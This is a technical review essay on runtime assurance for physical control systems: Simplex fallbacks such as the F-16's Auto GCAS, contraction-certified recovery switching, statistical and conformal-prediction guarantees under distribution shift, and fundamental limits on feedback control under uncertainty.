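In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out above the Arizona desert during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. F-16s had carried the system for less than two years.

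Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human as the main controller. It continually predicts the path an automatic recovery would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path would enter a buffer above the ground, the system performs the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is clear. On the F-16, the fallback is always to roll to wings level, then pull up at five times the force of gravity. A different manoeuvre might sometimes be better, but engineers can verify this one in advance, and pilots know it from training.

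The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out when pilots would welcome an intervention, researchers in a 1995 study had them dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground.

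The system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The last rule is necessary because, with faulty navigation data, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98 percent. That makes it a valuable backup for a pilot who almost always pulls up unaided. It would be a weak safeguard for an unproven controller that needed rescuing every day, since commercial aviation standards allow a failure that breaks a safety constraint only if its probability is below one in a billion. The record of Auto GCAS therefore supports using the fallback as a second line of defence behind a competent main controller, and Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence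 in the main controller.

The standards organisation ASTM has adopted the Simplex architecture as a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as its first standard for runtime assurance. When an aircraft's main controller cannot meet existing standards, proponents want to certify the aircraft by thoroughly verifying the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback instead. A second edition also allows for filters that adjust commands rather than replace them.

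The architecture in the standard allows several fallbacks, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Fallbacks that are each correct on their own may still fail in combination. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone, one experimental system deals with the more critical threat first, as a human pilot would, and may enter the zone while doing so. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

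### Certifying the recovery

Many safety filters restrict the main controller near the edge of the safe set, where racing cars and fast drones perform best and where models are least reliable. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, preprint) proposes leaving the main controller unfiltered and certifying only that a recovery controller can bring the machine back. The proof uses contraction, the property that any two paths under the same controller move closer together. A Lyapunov function usually measures the distance to a resting point, but contraction also works when the recovery controller follows a moving target, such as a path around a parked van.

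Let A be the matrix of partial derivatives of the recovery controller's law of motion, and let M be a positive definite matrix that determines how to measure distance. M may depend on the state and on time. The contraction condition is

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA ≤ −2γM,

where Ṁ is the rate of change of M along the motion and γ > 0 is the contraction rate. The inequality between matrices means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. In one dimension, with ẋ = −0.5x and M = 1, it reads −1 ≤ −2γ, so γ = 0.5.

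The designer chooses a safe reference path for the recovery controller and surrounds it with a tube of radius r. Throughout the tube, the contraction condition must hold, every state must be safe, and the recovery controller must stay within the motors' limits. Let d(t) be the distance from the reference. If the switch happens at time τ anywhere inside the tube, then

d(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) · d(τ).

With a disturbance of size at most D, which may include errors in the model, the bound becomes

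d(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) · d(τ) + (D/γ) · (1 − e^(−γ(t−τ))), provided that D ≤ γr.

This has the form of input-to-state stability, with a residual error of at most D/γ. The condition on D ensures that, at the edge of the tube, the recovery pulls the state inwards at least as fast as the disturbance pushes it outwards.

With a contraction rate of γ = 0.5 per second and wind of up to 0.1 metres per second, the delivery robot's residual error is 20 centimetres, the same as in drive mode. A tube with a radius of 60 centimetres tolerates pushes of up to 0.3 metres per second. If the contraction rate were only 0.14 per second, the tube would tolerate pushes of up to only 0.084 metres per second, so the same wind would void the guarantee.

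The tube is still an invariant set, but only the recovery controller has to make it invariant. Simplex rests on the same idea, as Berrueta and colleagues acknowledge. Their certificate adds an explicit recovery speed, an explicit allowance for disturbances, and a test that evaluates a distance once instead of running a simulation.

### Choosing the moment to switch

The method also schedules the switch in advance. It predicts the main controller's path and finds when this path would first leave the tube. If the prediction is right, switching at any time up to then is safe. An optimiser chooses among these times by weighing the distance from the reference at the switch, the benefit of recovering instead of continuing, and the abruptness of the change in commands.

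To measure the benefit, Berrueta and colleagues define an energy E = d²/2 and compare how fast it changes under the two controllers:

G = ∇E · (F_recovery − F_main),

where each F is a controller's law of motion. If the robot is 40 centimetres from a straight reference and the main controller steers it outwards at 0.3 metres per second, E rises by 0.12 per second. The recovery controller would lower it by 0.08 per second, so G = −0.20. A positive G would mean that a switch makes matters worse for the moment.

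Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor also checks the measured state at every update. The robot is sure to stay in the tube for the next h seconds if

E + hĖ + ½Lh² ≤ r²/2,

where L is an upper limit on how sharply the rate Ė can change under the main controller. With L = 0.2, the robot in the example has 0.57 seconds, while at constant speed it would actually leave the tube after 0.67. Berrueta and colleagues say that the main controller needs no model, but somebody still has to know a valid L.

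### The drone and the racing car

Berrueta and colleagues simulated a drone that had to fly 12 metres past an obstacle as fast as possible in gusty wind. The controllers did not have the obstacle's exact size. Its half-widths ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 metres, so it always fitted inside a ball of radius 0.80 metres. The main controller followed a fast path planned around a ball of radius only 0.30 metres, and the recovery controller followed a detour around the full 0.80-metre ball.

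| Method | Trials without a collision | Mean time to goal | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 0 of 20 | none arrived | none |
| Backup filter | 20 of 20 | 6.7 seconds | 23 centimetres |
| Recovery switching | 20 of 20 | 5.2 seconds | 15 centimetres |

The standard barrier filter failed because the experimenters gave it the optimistic radius of 0.30 metres, much smaller than the obstacle's real radius. The result shows that a guarantee can fail when its assumptions are false. The other two methods had the correct upper limit on the obstacle's size, so the comparison does not show that barrier functions are worse.

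The comparison with the backup filter is fairer, since both methods used the same two controllers and the same 0.80-metre limit. The backup filter blends the two controllers' commands whenever its constraint is active. Recovery switching kept the fast plan unchanged until it switched once, and it reached the goal in 22.5 percent less time but passed closer to the obstacle. In seven trials the drone reached the edge of its tube before the planned switch, and the monitor successfully switched at that point.

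A computer had checked the tubes for undisturbed flight by dividing them into 351,654 cells. However, some gusts were stronger than the theorem on disturbances allows, so the drone's success in them is only an experimental result. The certified contraction rate was 0.14 per second, so an error takes about five seconds to halve, which is almost as long as the whole flight.

The team also ran the method on a full-size IndyNXT racing car in the rain at Putnam Park Road Course, at up to 20 metres per second. The main controller followed an aggressive line that relied on more grip than the wet track offered, and the recovery controller followed a cautious one. The tube allowed the car to be up to 1.41 metres off the cautious line if it was not moving sideways, or to move sideways at up to 0.82 metres per second if it was exactly on the line. Both controllers updated their predicted paths about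 ten times a second, looking five seconds ahead each time.

The monitor triggered eight recoveries in half an hour. In one, it forecast that within 1.68 seconds the car would no longer be able to return to the tube, and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds later. The total error was the sideways offset in metres plus the sideways speed in metres per second. Over the eight events, its median fell from 0.38 before the switch to 0.04 after the recovery, and every value afterwards was below 0.09.

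The car experiment shows that the calculations are fast enough for a real vehicle. It provides less evidence about safety, because the onboard version simplified the motion to two variables and approximated the effect of the switch, and there was no comparison run without the monitor. In the recovery the paper describes in detail, the offset and the sideways speed both stayed below 0.5. The energy therefore reached at most half of the tube's limit, so this recovery did not test the switch near the tube's edge.

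A larger tube would let the main controller run longer. Berrueta and colleagues enlarge it step by step by bending an ellipse into more complicated shapes, and accept each step only after a computer has verified the whole boundary. In an example with two variables, the final tube had about twice the area of the initial one and covered 83 percent of the largest possible safe set.

### Recovery regions for the current context

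A recovery set that has to cover all conditions can be needlessly small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) builds the set for the present conditions only. The test case is a parcel delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path along a pavement. How well a fallback can bring the robot back depends on which way the path bends and how sharply.

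Before deployment, they compute an ellipse of small offsets and heading errors inside which the fallback contracts for every curvature. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and the possible states into boxes. For each range and box, a computer bounds all the paths that could start there. If these paths stay within one metre and end in the ellipse, the box belongs to the recovery region for that range. If not, the computer splits the box and checks the smaller boxes.

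During operation the robot looks at the path ahead, picks out the curvature ranges it may meet during a recovery, and uses only the states that their regions have in common:

R_now = intersection of R_k over all curvature ranges k that may occur.

On a straight stretch, the limits for sharp bends no longer apply, so the main controller is less restricted. The robot also has several fallback controllers with different speeds and look-ahead distances. The main controller may continue as long as at least one of them can recover from the predicted next state.

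Jäger and colleagues report that the robot met its safety requirement when they injected faults, and that the system successfully guarded a controller trained to imitate recorded driving. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. In a simulation that used the design equations, it was enough for the monitor to look one step ahead. They used a more realistic simulation to find out how far ahead it must look when the robot also has unmodelled dynamics.

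The paper argues that a state that lies in all the relevant regions remains recoverable even if the curvature changes from one range to another during the recovery, but this does not follow in general. The paving and leaves modes each bring the robot back from any starting point, so every state lies in both recovery regions, yet alternating between the two modes every second makes the error grow. The argument is sound inside the ellipse, because the same measure of distance shrinks there for every curvature. For states outside the ellipse, the designer would also have to compute paths along which the curvature changes.

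The method also requires knowledge of the conditions throughout a recovery. A map can supply the curvature of the path ahead, but not the grip on the next stretch of leaves or the strength of the next gust. If the robot wrongly rules out a condition, it uses a region that is too large and switches to the fallback too late.

### When the fallback is in doubt

Proving the fallback safe instead of the main controller still requires a correct model. If leaves reduce the robot's braking from 1 metre per second squared to 0.3, it needs 3.75 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. A monitor designed for dry paving lets the robot come within 1.2 metres of the bicycle before switching to the fallback, which then cannot stop the robot in time. The fallback is often gentler than the main controller, so its model is more reliable during normal operation. But it takes over in whatever state the main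 controller has left the robot, perhaps with the tyres already sliding, so the model must also be accurate at the edge of the recovery set. If both controllers share a sensor, it can give them both wrong readings at the same time.

Some machines cannot stop safely. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so designers may give it a circle in which to wait, and a spacecraft can retreat to an orbit that keeps clear of its target. Either may be able to stay there only until its fuel runs out. A delivery robot can safely stop almost anywhere, but not on a level crossing. Its set of safe resting states must therefore exclude the crossing, and the monitor must not let the robot enter unless the fallback can drive it off the far side.

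A Simplex system that returns control as soon as the state is back inside the recovery set may alternate rapidly between full acceleration and full braking, which wears out the motors and alarms passengers. Hobbs and colleagues recommend barrier filters as a smoother alternative, but Jäger and colleagues list chattering among those filters' drawbacks. How steeply the filter reacts partly explains the disagreement. At 1 metre per second, an error of two centimetres in the measured gap changes the robot's permitted acceleration by 0.02 if α = 1, but by up to 1 if α = 50, which is half the range between full braking and full acceleration.

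Switching between several fallbacks can also undo the recovery, as with the paving and leaves modes, unless the system stays in each one for a minimum dwell time. Jäger and colleagues instead allow a switch only to a fallback with a shorter worst-case recovery time than the current one, which limits the number of switches in one recovery.

They return control to the main controller once the robot is well inside the ellipse, and argue that no dwell time is needed there. This is safe because the fallback can recover from anywhere in the ellipse. But it does not guarantee that the whole system is stable, because the ellipse is based on the fallback's motion and nobody has proved anything about the main controller's. If the main controller keeps steering towards the kerb, the robot may keep swinging back and forth safely without ever reaching the customer's door.

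Berrueta and colleagues avoid the cycle by switching in only one direction. Once the recovery controller takes over, it stays in control, because switching back to the main controller would require a certified condition that they leave to future work. On a street where something triggers the fallback every few minutes, the robot would soon lose its capable main controller and drive the rest of the route on the cautious recovery controller.

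## Settling for a guarantee with a stated probability

A fixed margin, an adaptive law and a proven fallback all depend on a trusted model. Without one, engineers can still record what the system does and derive a claim from the data. The claim usually comes with a probability, which is how often the property holds in operation, and a confidence, which is how likely the sampling was to produce a correct claim.

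Suppose the delivery robot completes 300 independent test runs without leaving the pavement. If it failed in one percent of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about five percent. The engineer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails in less than one percent of runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) covers the case with k failures in N runs, where the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. It tests whole runs with the safety filter on, so the data include any effect of the filter on the states the system visits.

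This method requires many runs when failures are rare. To show that a failure has a probability below one in a billion, the aviation figure from the previous section, the robot would need to complete about three billion runs without a failure. The runs must also take place under the conditions the robot will later face.

### Certifying stability from observed steps

If the modes are linear, a limited number of observations can support a claim about every possible sequence of modes. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the engineer sees only the states, not the laws of motion or the active mode. From these observations it computes an upper limit on the joint spectral radius ρ, which is the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence of modes can produce. The system is stable under arbitrary switching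 exactly when ρ is below 1. For the paving and leaves modes, ρ is 2.12 with the original steering factor of 2, and 0.88 with a better design that reduces the factor to 0.6.

To certify the better design, an engineer starts the robot N times with a random offset and heading error xᵢ, and records the state yᵢ one second later. A computer then looks for the quadratic function V with the smallest r such that

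V(yᵢ) ≤ r²·V(xᵢ) for every sample i.

Scenario optimisation, a theory of optimisation with randomly sampled constraints, limits the share ε of unseen cases that violate this inequality. With confidence 1 − β, ε is at most the solution of

Σ C(N, j)·εʲ·(1 − ε)^(N−j) = β, with j running from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from N, and d is the number of free quantities in the fit. With two state variables, d is 3 because the shape of V has two free quantities and r is the third. The limit does not depend on the laws of motion because at most d samples determine the fit, and removing any of the others would not change it.

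A function that falls almost everywhere does not prove stability. Kenanian and colleagues give an example that multiplies x by 0.14 and y by 1.35 at each step. If we replace 1.35 with 1.001, x² + y² falls in 97 percent of all directions, yet y grows without limit unless it starts at zero.

They close this gap with geometry. A linear mode maps a point between two others to a point between their images. The directions that satisfy the inequality therefore also limit the growth in the gaps between them, at the price of a larger r. If V = x² + y² and violations cover at most a share ν of the directions in any one mode, then

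ρ ≤ r / cos(πν/2).

All the violations might belong to one mode, so ν can be as large as ε divided by the probability of the rarest mode. If paving and leaves are equally likely, the limits at 95 percent confidence are:

| Samples | Largest share of violations, ε | Upper limit on ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 percent | 1.40 |
| 50 | 12 percent | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 percent | 0.88 |

Twenty samples are too few to support a conclusion, but fifty are enough to certify stability. The five percent is the chance of drawing a misleading set of samples, not the share of runs in which the robot becomes unstable. If the limit is correct, it covers every switching sequence, including one chosen by an attacker, whereas mean-square stability concerns only an average over random sequences.

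The method needs a lower limit on how often each mode appears in the data. If ice appears in one sample out of a thousand, 1,000 samples miss it with a probability of 37 percent. An engineer who states this frequency correctly gets no certificate from 1,000 samples, because ν could exceed 1. If the engineer does not know about the ice, the method still issues a certificate, but it does not cover ice.

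More state variables require far more data, especially if the level curves of V are long, thin ellipses. Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2025), in *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme*, use early samples to find coordinates that make the ellipses almost round, then sample evenly in those coordinates. Their test case has five state variables and models agents trying to reach agreement while their network switches among three unknown patterns. Certifying it with 95 percent confidence took 5,400 samples without adaptation and 2,200 with their optimisation method. An earlier two-step method needed 1,600, and a heuristic that reuses old samples needed 600. The heuristic may not find the best coordinates, but the confidence statement is valid for any coordinates. However, the engineer must be able to choose the starting states, which is easier in a laboratory than on a street.

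### Learning the certificate or learning the system

V can be fitted directly to the samples, or found indirectly by first estimating a matrix for each mode and then looking for a V that works for the estimated system. Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2026), in *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control*, compared the two methods on the same agreement problem, now with noisy measurements.

Their indirect method uses half the data to identify the system. It assigns each sample to the mode that explains it best, refits each mode by least squares, and repeats both steps. On the other half, it counts how often the prediction error exceeds a chosen size, then uses the binomial distribution to turn this count into an upper limit on the probability of such an error. Finally, it increases the estimated system's growth rate to allow for noise and prediction errors.

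With mild Gaussian noise, the indirect route certified stability after about 800 samples, compared with about 2,200 for the direct route, and needed much less computing time. When one sample in 250 had noise a thousand times larger, only the indirect route produced a certificate. The direct route has to satisfy its inequality on every sample, including the corrupted ones, whereas the indirect route's identification algorithm discards the samples that fit worst.

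This comparison doesn't settle which route to choose, because its direct method did not use adaptive sampling. The 2025 figure of 600 samples is lower than 800, but those samples contained no noise. Vuille and colleagues also note that identifying a switched system is computationally hard in general, so the indirect route relies on heuristics that may fail on other systems. A poor identification may leave the engineer without a certificate, but it would not make a certificate invalid, because the second half of the data would reveal large errors.

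### Planning with uncertain probabilities

Many decisions of an autonomous system have several possible outcomes. A Markov decision process describes them with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability for each next state. Designers rarely know these probabilities exactly, so an interval Markov decision process gives a range for each. A robust planner chooses the action with the best worst case:

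V(s) = max over actions a of min over permitted p of Σ p(s′)·V(s′).

In this formula, V(s) is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from state s, and p contains the probabilities of the next states s′.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a detour that succeeds with a probability of 97 percent, or cross a busy market. On each attempt at the market it arrives with a probability between 90 and 98 percent, has to turn back and try again with 2 to 6 percent, and gets stuck for good with 0 to 4 percent. In the worst case it gets stuck with 4 percent, turns back with 6 and arrives with 90, so

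V = 0.90 + 0.06V, which gives V = 95.7 percent.

The robust planner takes the detour. A planner that used the midpoints of the ranges would calculate a 97.9 percent chance of success at the market and go that way. If more data narrow the ranges until the worst case is a 2.5 percent chance of getting stuck, 4.5 percent of turning back and 93 percent of arriving, the guaranteed chance of success rises to 97.4 percent and the robust planner also chooses the market.

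The planner considers the worst p at each step separately, so the guarantee holds however fast the probabilities change, as long as they stay within their ranges.

### Updating the ranges during a mission

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, narrow such ranges while the robot works. They use continuous-time Markov chains, which describe events by their rates, and check a separate chain for each plan. For events that happen regularly, the estimated rate after n events in time t is

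λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

The prior estimate λ₀ counts as much as t₀ hours of observation. Since experts disagree about both numbers, the method accepts a range for each and computes the lowest and highest λ that result. For example, experts might expect the delivery robot to meet between one and three blockages an hour, and their opinion might be worth 10 to 20 hours of data. After 150 blockages in 100 hours, the range for the rate narrows to between 1.42 and 1.75 an hour.

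Now a street festival raises the true rate to six blockages an hour. After ten hours and 60 blockages, the robot's estimated range is only 1.77 to 2.08, because the old data outweigh the new. Even if the robot discards all data from before the festival, its range is only 2.7 to 4.5, because the experts had ruled out a rate of six. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that its linearly updated intervals can follow a changing environment, but the planner's guarantee fails while the intervals lag behind the true values.

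Catastrophic events need different treatment because the robot has no record of them. Zhao and colleagues ask experts only for statements such as "the rate is below 10⁻⁸ with a probability of 88 percent". They then compute the lowest and highest estimates of this rate over all prior distributions that agree with these statements and with the time that has passed without such an event.

A simulated underwater robot inspects six mooring chains of floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet. Before each cleaning attempt, it checks whether each plan for the remaining chains keeps the probability of catastrophic damage to at most five percent and the expected energy use within what is left in the battery. Among the plans that pass, it chooses one that cleans the most chains.

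At the third chain, all eight plans passed the first check, but the first cleaning attempt failed. The failure used energy and raised the estimated failure rate, and only seven plans passed the next check. After a second failure, five plans still passed, and the third attempt succeeded. The mission shows how a guarantee can be recomputed as conditions change, but it was a simulation that treated several rates, such as those for travel and inspection, as known.

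### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction surrounds the output of any predictor, such as a neural network, with a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability 1 − α. It does not estimate transition probabilities.

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. The engineer collects 99 fresh cases, called the calibration set, and measures the distance between prediction and outcome in each. These distances are the scores. To get 90 percent coverage, the robot draws a circle around each new prediction whose radius is the 90th smallest score. With n scores, the general rule is to take the one with rank

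⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90 percent. This argument doesn't require the network to be accurate, but an inaccurate network has larger scores and therefore larger circles.

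Robots can use the result to decide when to switch to a fallback controller. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a threshold in this way so that the fallback takes over when the main controller's next actions are likely to spill a bottle.

The proof no longer holds when the environment changes, because the new case doesn't come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the scores used to be spread evenly between zero and one metre, the radius is about 0.9 metres. If people then move more erratically, so that the scores are spread evenly between zero and two metres, a circle with that same radius contains only 45 percent of outcomes.

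The robot may cause the change itself, for example if pedestrians react to the distance it keeps. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating safety margins changes the agents' behaviour, which may invalidate the guarantee behind those margins. It therefore includes an allowance for this shift.

### Paying a penalty for the shift

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits the loss of coverage by the size of the shift. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), each calibration case i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and

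coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ).

The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes if case i and the new case are swapped. It is the largest amount by which the swap changes the probability of any event, so it lies between 0 and 1.

In the pedestrian example, dᵢ is 0.5 for every case from before the change. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage falls to 40.5 percent, close to the true coverage of 45 percent. Once 49 of the 99 cases come from after the change, the guaranteed coverage is 65 percent with equal weights and 86 percent with weights that shrink by five percent with each step into the past. But when only five cases come from after the change, the guaranteed coverage with the shrinking weights is just 53 percent.

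Sensors cannot measure dᵢ directly, so the designer has to assume a limit on it. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), which applies the method to predictive control, assumes that the distribution of model errors changes gradually with distance from the calibration data. This is plausible when a drone flies slightly faster than before, but not when a robot drives from dry paving onto ice. The method in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) enlarges its regions in advance to allow for an assumed maximum shift, and overrides the learned controller if any trajectory in the region would violate the specification. If the limit is too high, the system intervenes needlessly, and if it is too low, the coverage is no longer guaranteed.

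### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no limit on the shift. Their method checks after each step whether the region contained the outcome, and adjusts the error level αₜ that it uses for the next region:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + g·(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and g sets the speed of adaptation. An error lowers αₜ, which makes the next region larger. If αₜ falls below zero, the region includes every possible outcome, so no error can occur until αₜ has risen again. This keeps αₜ between −g and 1 + g. Adding up the updates then shows that, after T steps,

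|average error − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + g) / (gT).

The inequality holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an attacker. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and the paper's value of g = 0.005, the right side is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions the average error could be as high as 28 percent, and guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 predictions.

Suppose a crowd leaves a stadium and moves so differently that every new score is larger than all 99 calibration scores, and nobody recalibrates. Each error lowers αₜ by 0.0045:

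| Predictions since the change | Errors so far | αₜ for the next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.055 |
| 22 | 22 | 0.001 |
| 23 | 23 | −0.0035 |
| 30 | 23 | 0 |

The first 23 predictions are all wrong. If the robot makes ten predictions a second and drives at 1.5 metres per second, it travels almost three and a half metres while making them, three times its stopping distance on dry paving. After that, one prediction in every ten is wrong, and the other nine are regions that include every possible outcome. The error rate is 12 percent after 1,000 predictions and 10.2 percent after 10,000, so it approaches the target even though no region is both correct and useful.

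With g = 0.05, the first run of errors would last only three predictions, but a single error in calm conditions would change the regions ten times as much. Gibbs and Candès describe this trade-off between adaptability and stability. Their method can also recompute the scores' quantiles from recent data, which would end the useless pattern above, but only once enough new cases have arrived. Monitors that detect a shift can start the recalibration sooner.

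Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, regions with a fixed α failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ones stayed close to 90 percent coverage. However, each plotted value is an average over 500 trading days, so a run of ten errors lowers it by less than two percentage points. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls average coverage over the stream a weaker guarantee than the usual one. That may be acceptable to an investor who makes many small bets, but a robot can injure someone with its first wrong prediction after a change.

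### What the probability means for a single run

Even without shift, 90 percent coverage is an average over all cases. If 5 percent of pedestrians are running children and the circle never contains them, overall coverage is still 90 percent as long as the circle contains 94.7 percent of everyone else. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups, and that measured coverage in deployment can fall below the nominal level.

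A run also consists of many predictions. If the robot makes twenty while passing a pedestrian, 90 percent coverage for each one does not guarantee anything about all twenty together, because the permitted chances of failure add up to more than 100 percent. To guarantee 90 percent for the whole encounter, the designer can allow each prediction a 0.5 percent chance of failure, which requires at least 199 calibration cases. The designer can also treat each encounter as one case and use its largest prediction error as the score.

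The stated probability also doesn't limit how far outside the predicted region the actual position can be. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) distinguishes between covering most of the probability and being geometrically accurate. A region may contain 99 percent of future positions while the remaining one percent lie far outside it, perhaps in the robot's path.

Approximations can weaken the guarantee further. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a neural network estimates the safety margin during operation, and the robot narrowly missed its target of 99 percent safety. According to the paper, errors in the network caused the shortfall, and performance would probably suffer if the distribution shifted after deployment.

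If conditions match the calibration data, the operator of 10,000 similar robots can use a one percent failure probability to plan for about 100 failures. But a pedestrian in front of one robot cannot tell from this figure whether the robot will fail in that encounter, or how serious the failure would be.

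## How much change any controller can handle

Each guarantee so far applies to one particular controller. Some theorems instead limit how much change any feedback law can handle, where a feedback law is any rule that computes the next command from past observations, however complicated the rule and however long its memory. Advocates of adaptation expect feedback to cope with large changes because the controller keeps learning, but these limits also apply to controllers that learn, so a cleverer adaptive law can't overcome them.

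### Gains that vary at random

An early result of this kind comes from Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*. They showed with a simple example that optimal control over an unlimited future has no solution once the uncertainty in a system's parameters exceeds a certain threshold. Let x be the delivery robot's offset from its line and u its steering command, with one update per second:

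x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t).

The surface multiplies the existing offset by a, and b is the effect of the steering. Both take new random values every second, independently of the past. The controller is given their averages and variances but must choose u before it can observe their effect.

For a given x, the expected square of the next offset is

E[a²]·x² + 2E[ab]·x·u + E[b²]·u².

This is lowest at u = −(E[ab]/E[b²])·x, where it equals m·x² with

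m = E[a²] − E[ab]²/E[b²].

No other command gives a smaller value, so after t seconds the expected square is at least mᵗ·x(0)² under any feedback law. The law just derived attains this bound. A controller can therefore make the expected square go to zero if and only if m is below 1. Control theorists call this convergence mean-square stability.

If b is known and not zero, m is the variance of a. The average of a drops out because the controller can cancel it. If a averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the variance is 0.81 and the robot returns to its line. If a averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the variance is 1.44. The expected square of the offset then grows by at least 44 percent every second, even though the surface halves the offset on average.

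Uncertain steering can also rule out mean-square stability. If a is exactly 3 and b varies at random with a standard deviation of more than 35 percent of its average, m exceeds 1 and no feedback law achieves mean-square stability.

Accuracy suffers well before the system becomes unstable. Kostina, Peres and colleagues, in *Rate-limited control of systems with uncertain gain*, add a random disturbance with variance σ_w² to each step and take b as known. The expected squared offset is then at least σ_w²/(1 − σ_a²) in the long run, where σ_a² is the variance of a. With a disturbance standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the typical offset is at least 11 centimetres when σ_a² is 0.81, and 50 centimetres when it is 0.99.

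An optimal controller is not necessarily stable. Planners often discount future costs by a factor α per step, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, proved that with such discounting an optimal rule exists whenever m is below 1/α. For example, with α = 0.95 and m = 1.03, an optimal rule exists, but under it the expected square grows by at least three percent per step.

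### Frequent change that a controller can predict

When a is independent of its past values, observing them does not help to predict the next one. Real surroundings usually have some pattern. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, reports the exact limit for a system with two hidden modes:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where w is a random disturbance and the gain A is either A₁ or A₂. The mode changes with probability p at each step, and the controller observes x but not the mode. It can achieve mean-square stability if and only if

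(A₂ − A₁)²·p(1 − p) < 1.

Suppose the robot drives over two kinds of surface that look the same. Each second, one halves the robot's offset (gain 0.5) and the other multiplies it by 3.5.

| Chance of a change per second, p | Average time between changes | (A₂ − A₁)²·p(1 − p) | Can any controller stabilise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 0.81 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 5 seconds | 1.44 | No |
| 0.5 | 2 seconds | 2.25 | No |
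| 0.8 | 1.25 seconds | 1.44 | No |
| 0.9 | 1.1 seconds | 0.81 | Yes |

The condition is another form of the uncertainty threshold. When the offset is large compared with the disturbance, the controller can tell from the last step which mode was active. If the gain was 0.5 and p is 0.1, the next gain averages 0.8, so the best command is u = −0.8x. With 90 percent probability the gain stays at 0.5 and the next offset is −0.3x. With 10 percent probability it changes to 3.5 and the next offset is 2.7x. The expected square of the next offset is therefore (0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 7.29)x² = 0.81x², where 0.81 is the variance of the next gain given the last mode.

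At p = 0.9 the same reasoning works with the modes exchanged. After a gain of 0.5, the next gain is probably 3.5, so the controller uses u = −3.2x and again reduces the expected square of x to 0.81 times its previous value. This limit depends on how unpredictable the changes are, so frequent but predictable change does no harm, whereas a dwell-time condition limits how often the modes may change.

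The controller does need information about the pattern. If it used p = 0.1 when the true value was 0.9, it would multiply the expected square by 6.57 after a second on the first surface. Designers can ignore the pattern's effect on stabilisability only if the two gains differ by less than 2, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. For more modes and state variables, Guo gives a condition as coupled matrix equations, one for each mode.

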